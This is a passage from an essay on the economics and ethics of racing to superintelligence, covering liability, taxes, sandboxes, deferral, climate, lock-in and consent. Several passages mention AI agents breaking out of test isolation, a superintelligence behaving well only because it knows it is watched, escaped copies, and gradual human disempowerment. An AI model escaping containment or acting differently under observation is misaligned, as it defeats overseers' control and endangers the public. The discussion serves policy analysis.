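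Compulsory insurance can make up for the firm's limited wealth. If the law required cover for the full 5,000, a fair premium would be 50 without safeguards and 5 with them, so the firm would pay 4 to install them. The insurer would also have a reason to check that the safeguards worked. But insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and they have few from autonomous agents. A flaw in one popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which might bankrupt the insurer as well.

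A firm pays a tax before anything goes wrong. In the example, a tax of 49 on a launch without safeguards and 4.9 on a launch with them would make the firm face the full expected damage. Acemoglu and Lensman use their formula to calculate the ideal tax for each sector. In the sector where the firm switches 11 years too soon, the tax would be about 20% of output in year 29, falling to about 12% in year 40 as the fear of disaster fades.

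To set taxes like these, a government would have to know how harmful the technology could be in every sector. A single rate is simpler, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so if the most harmful sectors bear the least of their own damage, they will still adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which the safer sectors choose freely and the more dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox does better than leaving firms alone if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and the sectors differ only in how much damage they risk.

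None of these methods can put a workable price on extinction. Nobody would be left to sue or to collect on an insurance policy, so only a charge in advance could affect the developer. At the usual American figure of $10 million a life, a 1% risk of killing everyone costs Americans alone about $34 trillion. A tax of that size would effectively ban the launch. For risks this large, governments have to decide whether to permit the launch, and prices are more useful for harms like the break-ins of 2026.

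### Whether future benefits should reduce what a developer owes

OpenAI's leaders have compared building safeguards for AI with making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. "The goal wasn't to stop people from driving," they wrote, in a passage the Los Angeles Times quoted. Cars are very useful, but a driver who hits somebody still can't subtract the benefits of driving from the damages owed. Those benefits don't depend on excusing careless drivers from liability, and society would be worse off if drivers had less reason to be careful.

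The same reasoning applies to a developer that hopes its research will cure diseases. If it could have run the same research in a properly isolated test environment, the cures are no reason to leave the environment open. California's public nuisance claim uses roughly this comparison. Bonta accepts that AI has great potential for science and economic growth, but argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. That value is only the time and money OpenAI saved by not testing more safely, which is much less than the value of AI.

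A promised benefit matters more when some danger remains after every sensible precaution. Suppose the safeguards in the example cut the risk only to 0.5%, leaving expected damage of 25. A firm liable for all of it would expect to lose 19 and would cancel the launch, even though society would expect to gain 41. Full liability alone would then stop a worthwhile project, as defenders of fast development fear.

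One way to save the project is to charge the firm for any damage and promise to pay it 60 if the benefit to other people arrives. If there is an even chance of that, the firm's expected result is −19 + 30, or 11, the same as society's. The firm bears the risk that the benefit doesn't arrive, and it is probably the best judge of that risk. Reducing the firm's bill because of the promised 60 would be worse, since it would give the firm full credit for something worth 30 in expectation and weaken its reason to be careful.

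This is harder in practice. A small firm may go bankrupt before it receives its prize, and a government may refuse to pay once the cure exists. It is also difficult to measure what an invention has been worth to everyone who uses it, let alone to agree on the figure beforehand.

American law largely protects the makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits, because legislators feared that the cost of claims would drive them out of the market. People injured by the vaccines can instead claim from a fund paid for by a tax on each dose. The vaccines must still pass safety trials before they can be sold, so the protection doesn't leave the makers free to be careless. A levy on AI companies could similarly compensate the victims of their experiments, and no one would first have to agree on what ASI will be worth.

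## When early harms can be repaired later

A compensation fund pays people after a harm has occurred. Some advocates of ASI hope it will go further and remove the harm itself. If a superintelligence could clean up a polluted river for almost nothing ten years from now, spending billions on the river today would look wasteful. Leaving a present problem for a future ASI to solve is called deferral.

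Leaving a problem for later AI is sometimes the right choice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon search much faster, chemists who do more of this work today will make a difference only until the AI arrives. That difference could still be large, since a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year and arrives five years early saves 50,000 people. But because the difference is temporary, the work is less valuable than it would be without AI.

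Deferral depends on three conditions:

1. ASI arrives in time.
2. Whoever controls it directs it at the problem.
3. It can still undo the harm by then.

Suppose a problem does 2 units of damage a year, fixing it now costs 30 units, and an ASI expected in ten years could fix it for free. If the ASI does fix it, waiting costs 20 and saves 10. But if each of the three conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding, ASI fixes the problem only about 51% of the time. If people otherwise have to spend the 30 themselves after ten years, waiting costs about 35 on average, so it is better to fix the problem now. Waiting breaks even when the chance that ASI fixes the problem is two in three. If failure instead means a permanent loss of 100, the break-even chance is 90%.

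### What can wait and what can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a view that Forethought calls "all or nothing". On this view, an ASI will either be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) and take over permanently, or be aligned and solve every other problem. If so, alignment is the only thing worth working on in advance.

They agree that most of the preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes people's preferences can wait, because both will probably come late. They still want a few people to develop expertise now. But they think many other problems will arrive before the ASI that is supposed to solve them. AI that can mislead the public on a large scale may come before AI that can help governments deal with it. A group of people could also use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country or an AI company. That group would then control any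 later ASI, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Other problems arise late but can only be prevented early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major agreements on outer space by about 2027, though the date is uncertain because they base the prospect of a new treaty mostly on correspondence with senior international officials. The last important space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, and if the next lasts as long, rules written before anyone had ASI will still apply in the 2080s. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so if ASI comes soon, some of the people who will decide how to use it are already in office.

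Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to ASI. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning, the winner takes all the resources, and each country values its share at the square root of that share. Without an agreement, each country expects ½ × √1, or 0.5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 20%, each expects ½√0.8 + ½√0.2, or about 0.67, so both have reason to sign before the race ends. Afterwards, the winner would refuse the same agreement, because giving up 20% would reduce the value of its share from 1 to about 0.89.

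This also shows why the agreement might fail, since a winner with no reason to sign also has no reason to keep its word unless somebody can still enforce the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible would be very hard, but they hope AI could help.

People can sometimes make deferral safer by postponing the problem as well as the solution. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until they have had time to think about it with an ASI's help. Waiting would lose little, because the stars would still be there.

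Early work can also affect whether leaders use ASI on the right problems. Security rules may keep officials from using the best systems, and leaders who pick advisers for loyalty may prefer an AI that flatters them. These are reasons to work on officials' access to AI systems, and on the character of those systems, before they become superintelligent.

The weak point in this account is that MacAskill and Moorhouse have to guess which technologies will arrive before ASI and which after. A wrong guess would put a problem in the wrong group. They admit that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined yet.

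### The bet on climate change

Technology leaders have proposed deferring the problem of climate change more openly than any other. Elsayed-Ali (2025) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that future triumphs would include "fixing the climate". A month later, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt said of AI's growing demand for energy, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it." According to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*, he reasoned that the world isn't organised to meet its climate goals and won't reach them through conservation.

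Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI. That is a reason to check his claim, and the figures are good enough to do so.

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, or 3% of world demand. Consumption is rising because people use AI much more and for more demanding work, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year.

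Data centres' emissions are still small. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates them at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 35,000 million from burning fuel worldwide. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Ten years of emissions at that level would equal about five weeks of present global emissions from burning fuel.

Schmidt's claim is therefore much more defensible if he means only that governments shouldn't hold back AI because of its own emissions than if he means that they can relax about all other emissions too. If the world would otherwise halve its emissions steadily over ten years, but leaves them unchanged because it expects an ASI, it emits an extra 87,500 million tonnes, which is 25 times as much as the data centres. Further emissions also do harm even if the world misses its climate goals, because each extra tonne adds to the warming.

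AI could also reduce emissions. The IEA calculates that wide use of existing applications, such as controlling heating in buildings and choosing better routes for vehicles, could save 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. A quarter of that would offset the 350 million from data centres. But the agency sees "no momentum" that would ensure such wide use, and the savings could shrink if, for example, people switched from public transport to self-driving cars. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that weak policy support is one obstacle. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, while known uses of AI could save about 3%, so the two effects might roughly cancel. Writing in RiEnergia, analysts from the agency reject as overstated both the fear that AI will greatly accelerate climate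 change and the hope that AI alone will solve it.

None of these savings requires ASI, so they belong in the baseline. As Marcus points out, many don't even require the large language models that use so much electricity. Some of his other evidence is dated, including his complaint that such models fail at river-crossing puzzles.

ASI might add a breakthrough. A reader who commented on Marcus's article objected that the climate gets worse because people won't act, not because they don't know what to do. This familiar doubt about whether intelligence can solve political problems is a good objection to an ASI that only gives advice, but switching to clean energy would take much less political will if an ASI made it far cheaper than coal.

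ASI couldn't repair all the harm from climate change. With cheap energy, it might remove carbon dioxide from the air, and people could rebuild a flooded road. But it couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves or quickly regrow an ice sheet, and restoring an extinct species with all its former habitats might be impossible. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide would do 100 units of harm without ASI. Of these, 30 either occur before ASI arrives or are permanent, and there is an even chance that ASI will prevent or undo the other 70. The expected harm is then 30 + 35, or 65 units. Someone who accepts these numbers should want a carbon tax about two-thirds as high as someone who doesn't expect ASI would want.

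### How the path can change the end state

Leaving early harms for a future ASI to repair also assumes that those harms won't affect the ASI or the people in charge of it. That is mostly true of climate change, but not of harms that come from the race to build ASI, because the same race determines who builds it and how carefully.

Racing can make the launch itself more dangerous. Forethought warns that if skipping safety work speeds up growth, the most reckless companies and countries will get ahead, and the more careful ones may lower their standards to keep up. A developer with a six-month lead can run a three-month safety check and still launch first, but a one-month lead is too short. If skipping the check caused an accident, it would happen at the launch, so ASI would be no help with the consequences.

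Early control of AI can also concentrate power, perhaps permanently. This would be a form of lock-in, in which an early event or choice fixes a feature of the world so that later actors can't change it. Dictatorships have usually been vulnerable to the ruler's death and to disloyal soldiers and officials, but Forethought describes how a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty forever, even if they all came to regret it. Believers could alter their own minds, or their children's, so that they never lost their faith.

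A temporary lead can have lasting effects even without such technology. Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better weapons, and the modern state is still powerful largely because of that land. A country with an early lead in AI might similarly take most of the Solar System's resources, without having to attack anyone.

Lock-in isn't always bad. A constitution that protected everyone's rights forever would be a form of lock-in, though it would also preserve its authors' mistakes. The danger is that a path harm that looks temporary can have permanent effects. In the earlier example, the end state was worth 100 and the fast policy's path harms subtracted 5. If those harms also raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by ten percentage points, and life under it was worth only 20, they would subtract up to 8 more from the policy's expected value.

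Temporary harms can also have lasting effects by weakening institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many smaller disruptions could wear down a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that five serious shocks occur before ASI arrives and that a healthy society has a 5% chance of collapsing after each. Its total risk of collapse is about 23%. If layoffs and disinformation have weakened the society enough to raise the risk from each shock to 10%, the total is about 41%, even if no single layoff or false story did much damage.

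In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage for humanity. He believes we can come through it, but he thinks it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power they are about to receive. He also expects rapid job losses and an unprecedented concentration of wealth. Quartz summarises his worry as power growing faster than institutions, and notes that he calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" while helping to lead the pursuit of them. If he is right, anything that damages courts, elections or public trust during these years does extra harm, because people will need them when they decide what to do with ASI.

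*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any dramatic event, through small steps that each seem sensible. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well. That reason weakens as AI does more of this work. Competition pushes each organisation to replace people with AI, whether or not the overall result is good for people. This could end in an existential catastrophe even without any single great advance in AI.

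If control disappears that way, deferral fails the second condition. An ASI might be able to give people back their influence, but nobody who wanted this could direct the ASI to do it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like this one make an assumption of their own, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. The assumption is questionable because social disruption could interrupt the progress. Mass unemployment could remove the demand that pays for new data centres, or voters could demand a ban while their votes still count. These possibilities make the scenario less certain, but disruption is still dangerous because a society in economic collapse may also make poor decisions about AI.

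### Whether small harms prevent large ones

Early harms might instead make the end state better. People often take a danger seriously only after it has hurt somebody, and it is better to learn from a small accident than a fatal one. On this view, break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are useful warnings, and preventing all of them would leave us less prepared for something worse. Early benefits could also help. Forethought notes that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so they could become more careful if they gained more of AI's wealth before AI became catastrophically dangerous.

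People can learn the right lesson from a harm only if they notice it and identify the cause. A break-in is easier to learn from than a slow fall in the hiring of young workers, which has several possible explanations. Forethought worries that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. It suggests choosing a trigger point in advance, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

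The small harm also has to resemble the large one. When an agent breaks out of a badly isolated test, companies learn to isolate their tests better, but they may learn little about a superintelligence that behaves well in every test because it knows it is being watched.

People also need time to act on the lesson. In January 2026, Amodei favoured limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, because heavy regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. By September he wanted a slowdown. Waiting for evidence is sensible if it comes before the worst harm. Forethought argues that anyone who waits for certainty about very rapid AI progress will get it too late to prepare, and that little would be lost if much of the preparation turned out to be unnecessary.

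### The value of deciding later

Whether to wait for evidence depends on what people can learn by waiting and what they can undo afterwards. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being good, worth 100, or bad, worth −80. Delaying it by a year shrinks both figures by a tenth. If people launch it and can turn it off after a bad first year, they lose only 8.

| | Launch is permanent | People can turn it off after a year |
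|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 46 |
| Wait a year and find out whether it is good | 45 | 45 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 9 | 41.4 |

Launching now has a positive expected value in both columns. But if the launch is permanent, waiting to find out is worth 35 more than launching now, because people who wait launch only the good version. This difference is the option value of waiting, the extra value of being able to decide later with better information. If people can turn the technology off, launching now is slightly better. If they learn nothing by waiting, they only lose time.

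A small trial can capture much of the option value. Suppose people learn only by using the technology, and they launch a tenth of it for the first year. If it is bad, they are stuck with a tenth of the damage, or 8. If it is good, they get 91. The trial is worth 41.5 on average, much more than launching fully now or waiting without learning anything. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes the same choice for firms adopting AI. They can deploy it fully, wait, or pay a limited sum to learn from a pilot.

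The paper also cautions that deciding in stages isn't always possible. The person waiting needs a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. These are useful tests for deferral. Someone who leaves a concentration of power for ASI to fix may have no right to choose later. A trial of ASI at a tenth of its scale wouldn't necessarily limit the damage to a tenth, since one escaped copy might cause a catastrophe.

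### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman recommended adopting dangerous technology gradually, but they assumed that people learn about its dangers just by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) examines what happens if people have to use the technology to learn about its dangers.

His model has two periods. Adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability *μ* the AI is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The second period counts for a fraction *δ* of the first.

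If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully in the first period whenever

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the expected gain from continuing to use the AI if it proves safe, since people stop using it if it proves harmful. If *b* is 1, *d* is 4, *δ* is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 35%, people expect to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile even though they expect it to do more harm than good at first.

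If people can't reverse adoption, they have to live with any harmful AI they have adopted. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period. The last column is for "lab learning", in which tests find half of all harmful AI without anyone having to use it.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
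|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 28% | None | All | 42% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

(These figures follow from the payoffs Gans sets out. Two formulas in his 2024 manuscript don't match those payoffs, and one of them would recommend full reversible adoption up to a 61% chance of harm, when the correct limit is about 39%.)

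If people have to use AI to learn about it, that is a reason to adopt it faster, provided they can reverse the decision. If they can't, optimists should hold back a little and mild pessimists should try some AI. There is less reason to hurry when tests can reveal the danger without anyone using AI.

Gans thinks tests work best on direct effects, such as whether a medical device is safe, and are worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behaviour. A social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but cause harm once millions of people use it. This seems right, and it supports early use of AI tutors or office assistants that schools and firms could later drop.

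Governments can make adoption easier to reverse. Gans suggests supporting several AI designs, so that an alternative exists if the main one proves harmful. He cites the history of nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons steered the industry away from designs that might have been safer. He also suggests building a digital library of historical records with unalterable timestamps, so that people could later expose AI forgeries of the past.

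He writes about present AI, whose likely harms include lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and sets extinction aside. If launching an ASI were fatal, there would be no second period in which people could use what they had learned about the danger. His argument for early adoption therefore can't justify launching an ASI to find out whether it is safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In their model, nobody can reverse the spread of a technology. A company decides how far to expand it, and may care less than society about the harms or gain more from success. They prove that when the government doesn't know what the company will learn or how far its interests differ from society's, the policy with the best guaranteed result is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period.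 The cap rises as evidence of safety comes in and stops rising if the news is bad.

The company can still go slower than the cap allows. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying, and since the company is more eager to expand than society is, society should want to slow down too. A fixed tax could discourage expansion even when it was safe. The government also has no reason to abandon the cap halfway through, so companies can believe it will last.

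But the model leaves out foreign competitors, since it has only one company and a government that can measure the technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

They also say that the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models now looks premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and we have learned a lot from them. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in did little measured damage, so their judgement may still be correct, but a good result doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

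Stronger models could help with safety research, which is a reason to defer it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares doing a fixed amount of research early with doing it later. Early research protects people for longer, but some of it may become obsolete as models change. In the paper's scenario, waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have become less useful.

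In a simplified version, the danger is 2% in each of two stages of development, and safety knowledge *S* multiplies that danger by e^(−*S*). Research now produces 0.5 units of knowledge, while the same research with the second stage's stronger models would produce 1.0.

- Researching now reduces the danger to about 1.2% in both stages, for a total of 2.4%.
- Waiting leaves the first stage at 2% and reduces the second to 0.7%, for a total of 2.7%.

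Researching now is better, even though later research would be twice as productive. If half the early knowledge became obsolete by the second stage, the total danger from researching now would rise to almost 2.8%, and waiting would be very slightly better. Waiting is also better if all the early knowledge stays useful but the second stage is much more dangerous than the first. If the second stage's danger is 10%, researching now leaves a total danger of about 7.3%, compared with 5.7% for waiting. This case supports Bostrom's preference for pausing once the system exists, provided that developers who skipped the early research do pause then.

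## Whether good ends justify harms imposed on others

Much of the case for caution rests on the chance that ASI goes wrong. Suppose instead that a good end state is certain, and that a country of 10 million people can reach it by a fast route or a slow one. The fast route makes everyone who survives it rich in 20 years, but it poisons a valley of 500,000 people, killing 50,000 and ruining the rest. A blood test shows in advance who will die. The slow route makes everyone rich in 25 years and harms nobody.

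Since the country becomes rich on either route, the fast one's only advantage is that the wealth arrives five years sooner.

### What belongs in an outcome

Someone who looks only at how people live in year 30 will see no difference between the routes, because everyone alive is rich and the average leaves out the dead. *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1997), calls this result a "culmination outcome". A "comprehensive outcome" also includes how people got there, what they did and to whom. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would enjoy the most comfortable chair but doesn't want to be the one who rushes to grab it. If the host leads the guest to the chair, the culmination outcome is the same as if the guest had grabbed it, but the comprehensive outcome is better.

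Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. That definition allows the outcome to include the means used to reach the end result, so a consequentialist can object to the poisoning in more than one way.

Suppose wealth makes each year of life a tenth better. Five extra years of wealth are then worth about 5 million QALYs to the country. If each person who dies loses 40 years of life, and each person who is ruined loses 30% of their quality of life for ten years, the valley loses 3.35 million QALYs.

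| What the analyst counts | Better route |
|---|---|
| How people live in year 30 | Neither |
| Everyone's welfare, including along the way | Fast, by 1.65 million QALYs |
| The same, but harms that the government inflicts count double | Slow, by 1.7 million QALYs |

The middle row is a standard utilitarian calculation that already includes path harms. The last row uses Sen's wider description, because a death by poisoning counts as worse in it than an equally early death from disease. The slow route scores better once inflicted harms count about one and a half times as much as other harms.

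This doesn't rule out every sacrifice. If the only alternative to the fast route were to stay poor, and people alive now would enjoy the wealth for 20 years on average, the gain would be 20 million QALYs. Inflicted harms would then have to count about six times as much to outweigh it. People who believe in a right not to be poisoned may still reject the fast route, however large the gain.

Consequentialists and believers in rights also disagree when harming some people would stop someone else from harming more. Suppose a rival government's project would poison 100,000 people, and the fast route would prevent it. A consequentialist who thinks such killings are equally bad whoever commits them should take the fast route. A believer in rights can say that even then a government must not poison its own people. AI companies use a milder form of the consequentialist argument when they say that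 a more careless developer would otherwise get ahead.

Sen allows a position in between. In *Consequential Evaluation and Practical Reason* (2000), he discusses Arjuna, the warrior in the Mahabharata who hesitates before a just battle because he will have to kill people he loves. Sen thinks Arjuna can judge by consequences and still give special weight to what he himself will have done. But a consequentialism this flexible doesn't settle much, because people who agree on every fact about the valley can still disagree about how much extra weight the killing deserves.

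### Sacrifices for an ideal society

Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin both wrote against asking living people to suffer for a perfect society. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasts "utopian" reformers, who design the ideal society first and then rebuild everything to match, with "piecemeal" reformers, who look for the worst present evils and fix them one at a time. He has several complaints about the utopians:

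- People have no rational way to settle disagreements about the ideal, so its supporters end up using force.
- Rebuilding a society takes a long time and hurts many people, so the rulers have to ignore complaints, including the ones that would have told them about their mistakes.
- By the time the work is finished, people may no longer want the result.
- When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage.

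He adds in a later essay, *Utopia and Violence*, that no generation should be sacrificed for the sake of later ones.

Berlin, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), says that somebody who believed in a final solution to all human problems would think any sacrifice justified to reach it. The old excuse for such sacrifices is that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, but he observes that in the twentieth century the sacrifices continued and the promised result never came. He also thinks a perfect society is impossible in principle, because liberty, equality and other good things conflict, and no society can have them all in full.

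Some of these objections don't apply in the test case, because the benefit is certain to arrive and people will still want it. Others do, because the government still has to silence the valley to go ahead.

Popper's and Berlin's arguments apply less well to a cure for Alzheimer's. Almost everyone agrees that the disease is bad, doctors can check whether a treatment works, and no one has to redesign society to use it. Popper would probably have approved of seeking one, since disease is the kind of concrete evil he wanted reformers to fight. Berlin's point about conflicting values matters little here, because freedom from dementia doesn't take away anyone's liberty.

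But people can pursue a specific goal by utopian means. If the way to the cure is to build an ASI that also replaces most workers and changes how governments rule, Popper's worries about scale and error still apply. He favoured blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance, because a mistake in one does limited damage and people can correct it. A narrow AI system for drug discovery fits that description much better than an ASI. Anyone who uses the cure to justify the ASI needs to explain why the narrower system wouldn't be enough.

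Even a specific goal does not justify every means. Doctors accept this limit in their own work. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki says that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the people researchers study. A hospital may not infect one ward to find a vaccine for the others, even if it is sure to find one.

### Gains to some and losses to others

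A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain today to avoid worse pain later. This makes sense because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). When some people die so that others can have a better life, those who die don't share in it.

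Taken strictly, this objection would forbid too much. A new railway makes some shops lose customers, but few people think the shopkeepers have a right to stop it. The objection is strongest when the losses are severe and fall on a few people, while each winner gains only a little. In the test case, each person who dies loses 40 years of life, and each survivor gains half a QALY. Someone who rejects adding up gains and losses across people could instead compare the largest individual complaint on each side, and would then choose the slow route.

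The objection is weaker for the risk of extinction than for path harms. Bostrom's comparison with surgery works best when everyone faces the same risk and stands to gain. In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability of doom could also represent the expected fraction of people who die. Like Jones, he therefore treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to 20% of people certainly dying.

The certain death of 20% of people is morally very different from a gamble that everyone shares. In the first case, the survivors enjoy long lives because others died. If everyone takes the same gamble and loses, no one has benefited from another person's death, but humanity is gone. People who care most about fairness will find the first case worse, and people who care about humanity's survival will find the second worse. The model can't account for either concern.

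### Compensation that nobody pays

Economists can approve a change that hurts some people under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Roughly, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor thought economists could judge whether a change made compensation possible, but that whether to pay it was a political question.

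If getting rich five years sooner is worth $100,000 today to each of the 9.5 million people outside the valley, the gains come to $950 billion. If each of the 450,000 ruined people loses $500,000, the losses come to $225 billion, leaving aside the deaths. The winners could cover these losses for about $24,000 each, so the fast route easily passes the test. But if they keep the money, the valley is just as poor as if the route had failed the test.

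Sen objected that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners compensate the losers, nobody is worse off, and the change needs no test to justify it. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should care that the winners could have. The test is also unreliable, since Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass Kaldor's version and that reversing the change can then pass it too.

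Defenders answer that a government makes thousands of decisions, and that the losers from one will often win from another. This is reasonable for railways and tariffs, but it doesn't help someone whom a single decision kills or ruins for life.

Compensating the valley's families is harder because they suffer now and the wealth comes in 20 years. But if the wealth is certain, the government can borrow $225 billion today, pay the ruined families at once and repay the loan out of later taxes. At 3% interest it would owe about $406 billion in year 20, which a rich country could afford. Certainty therefore removes the main excuse for leaving people unpaid. If no one will lend on these terms, one likely reason is that lenders don't think the wealth is certain.

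Borrowing can't compensate the people who die, because money paid to their families compensates only the families. The government could pay the victims while they are still alive, but most people who knew they were going to die would refuse any sum. The winners could then never pay enough, and the fast route would fail the test.

The answer can change if nobody knows who will die. Suppose the poison could strike anyone in the country. Each person then faces a 0.5% risk of death, which costs $50,000 at the usual American figure of $10 million a life, and a 4.5% risk of ruin, which costs $22,500. Against that, each has a 95% chance of gaining $100,000. Everyone expects to come out ahead by $22,500, and the fast route passes with exactly the same number of deaths. (The $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks, and people may want far more to accept one chance in 200 of dying.)

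So the test allows harms much more readily when the victims have not yet been identified. This matters for ASI because forecasts of accidents or layoffs usually include the number of people affected but not their names. Those people are just as real, and some, such as young workers in the most exposed jobs, are already fairly easy to identify.

### A share for everyone at risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the benefits if the project goes well.

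They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which governments should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, especially when nobody could pay in full afterwards, for instance because the victim is dead or the culprit is bankrupt. Unlike liability rules that apply after an accident, the principle gives a claim to everyone the project endangers, including those who escape unharmed.

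How large should the girl's share be? They don't give a formula, but a simple one follows if we measure her losses in years. Suppose she has *L* years left and the launch kills everyone with probability *p*. If she gets her share only when the launch succeeds, it has to be worth at least

*pL*/(1 − *p*)

years of her present life. With 60 years left and a 10% risk, that is about 6.7 years. At a 50% risk it is 60 years, so the launch would have to make her future worth twice as much as it is now.

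If ASI makes the world as rich as its supporters expect, a small part of that wealth could give everyone a generous income. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the world economy would have to grow 50- to 75-fold, only about six doublings, before 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. They argue that in such a world, whether the winners give anything at all matters more than whether they are very generous, because even 0.1% of an enormous fortune could end poverty. They therefore want a guarantee that the share won't be zero.

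Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they favour agreeing on the shares before anyone knows who will build ASI.

The proposal specifies who should benefit from a success, but it doesn't establish that compensation makes the risk permissible, just as a burglar who leaves more money than he takes has still broken in. It also fits harms on the way to superintelligence less well than harms from launching it. Bostrom and his co-authors want to include everyone alive at the transition and anyone else it could harm, which would in principle cover people harmed along the way. But a scheme that pays out after success gives nothing to those who die before then, unless it pays them in advance.

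### Asking people first

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers with a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge begins to rise. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, and they say no. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver, unlike the AI developers, at least asked the people he would be putting at risk.

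He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since ASI could do far more good than saving five minutes. He also accepts that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to projects that affect everybody. If each person has a veto, nobody can ever build anything large, but if they don't, some people bear a risk they didn't agree to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says we shouldn't call that informed consent at all.

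Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. He thinks developers would need this even if extinction were impossible, because success would overturn the labour market and much else. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he specifies consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he says is "a bit much" even for him.

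He also anticipates the reply that people misjudge their own interests and would want a fast launch if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism, and though he doesn't reject all paternalism, he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95% chance of killing them all.

A majority vote works best when the risk falls evenly. It would not protect the people of the valley, because they are 5% of the country and the other 95% gain from the fast route. The route would go ahead even under a rule that required 90% support. Majority consent therefore needs protections for minorities, such as rights that no vote can remove or compensation that the winners must actually pay.

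A yes-or-no vote also limits people to a plan someone else wrote. The valley's residents might have proposed moving the project if they had had a say earlier.

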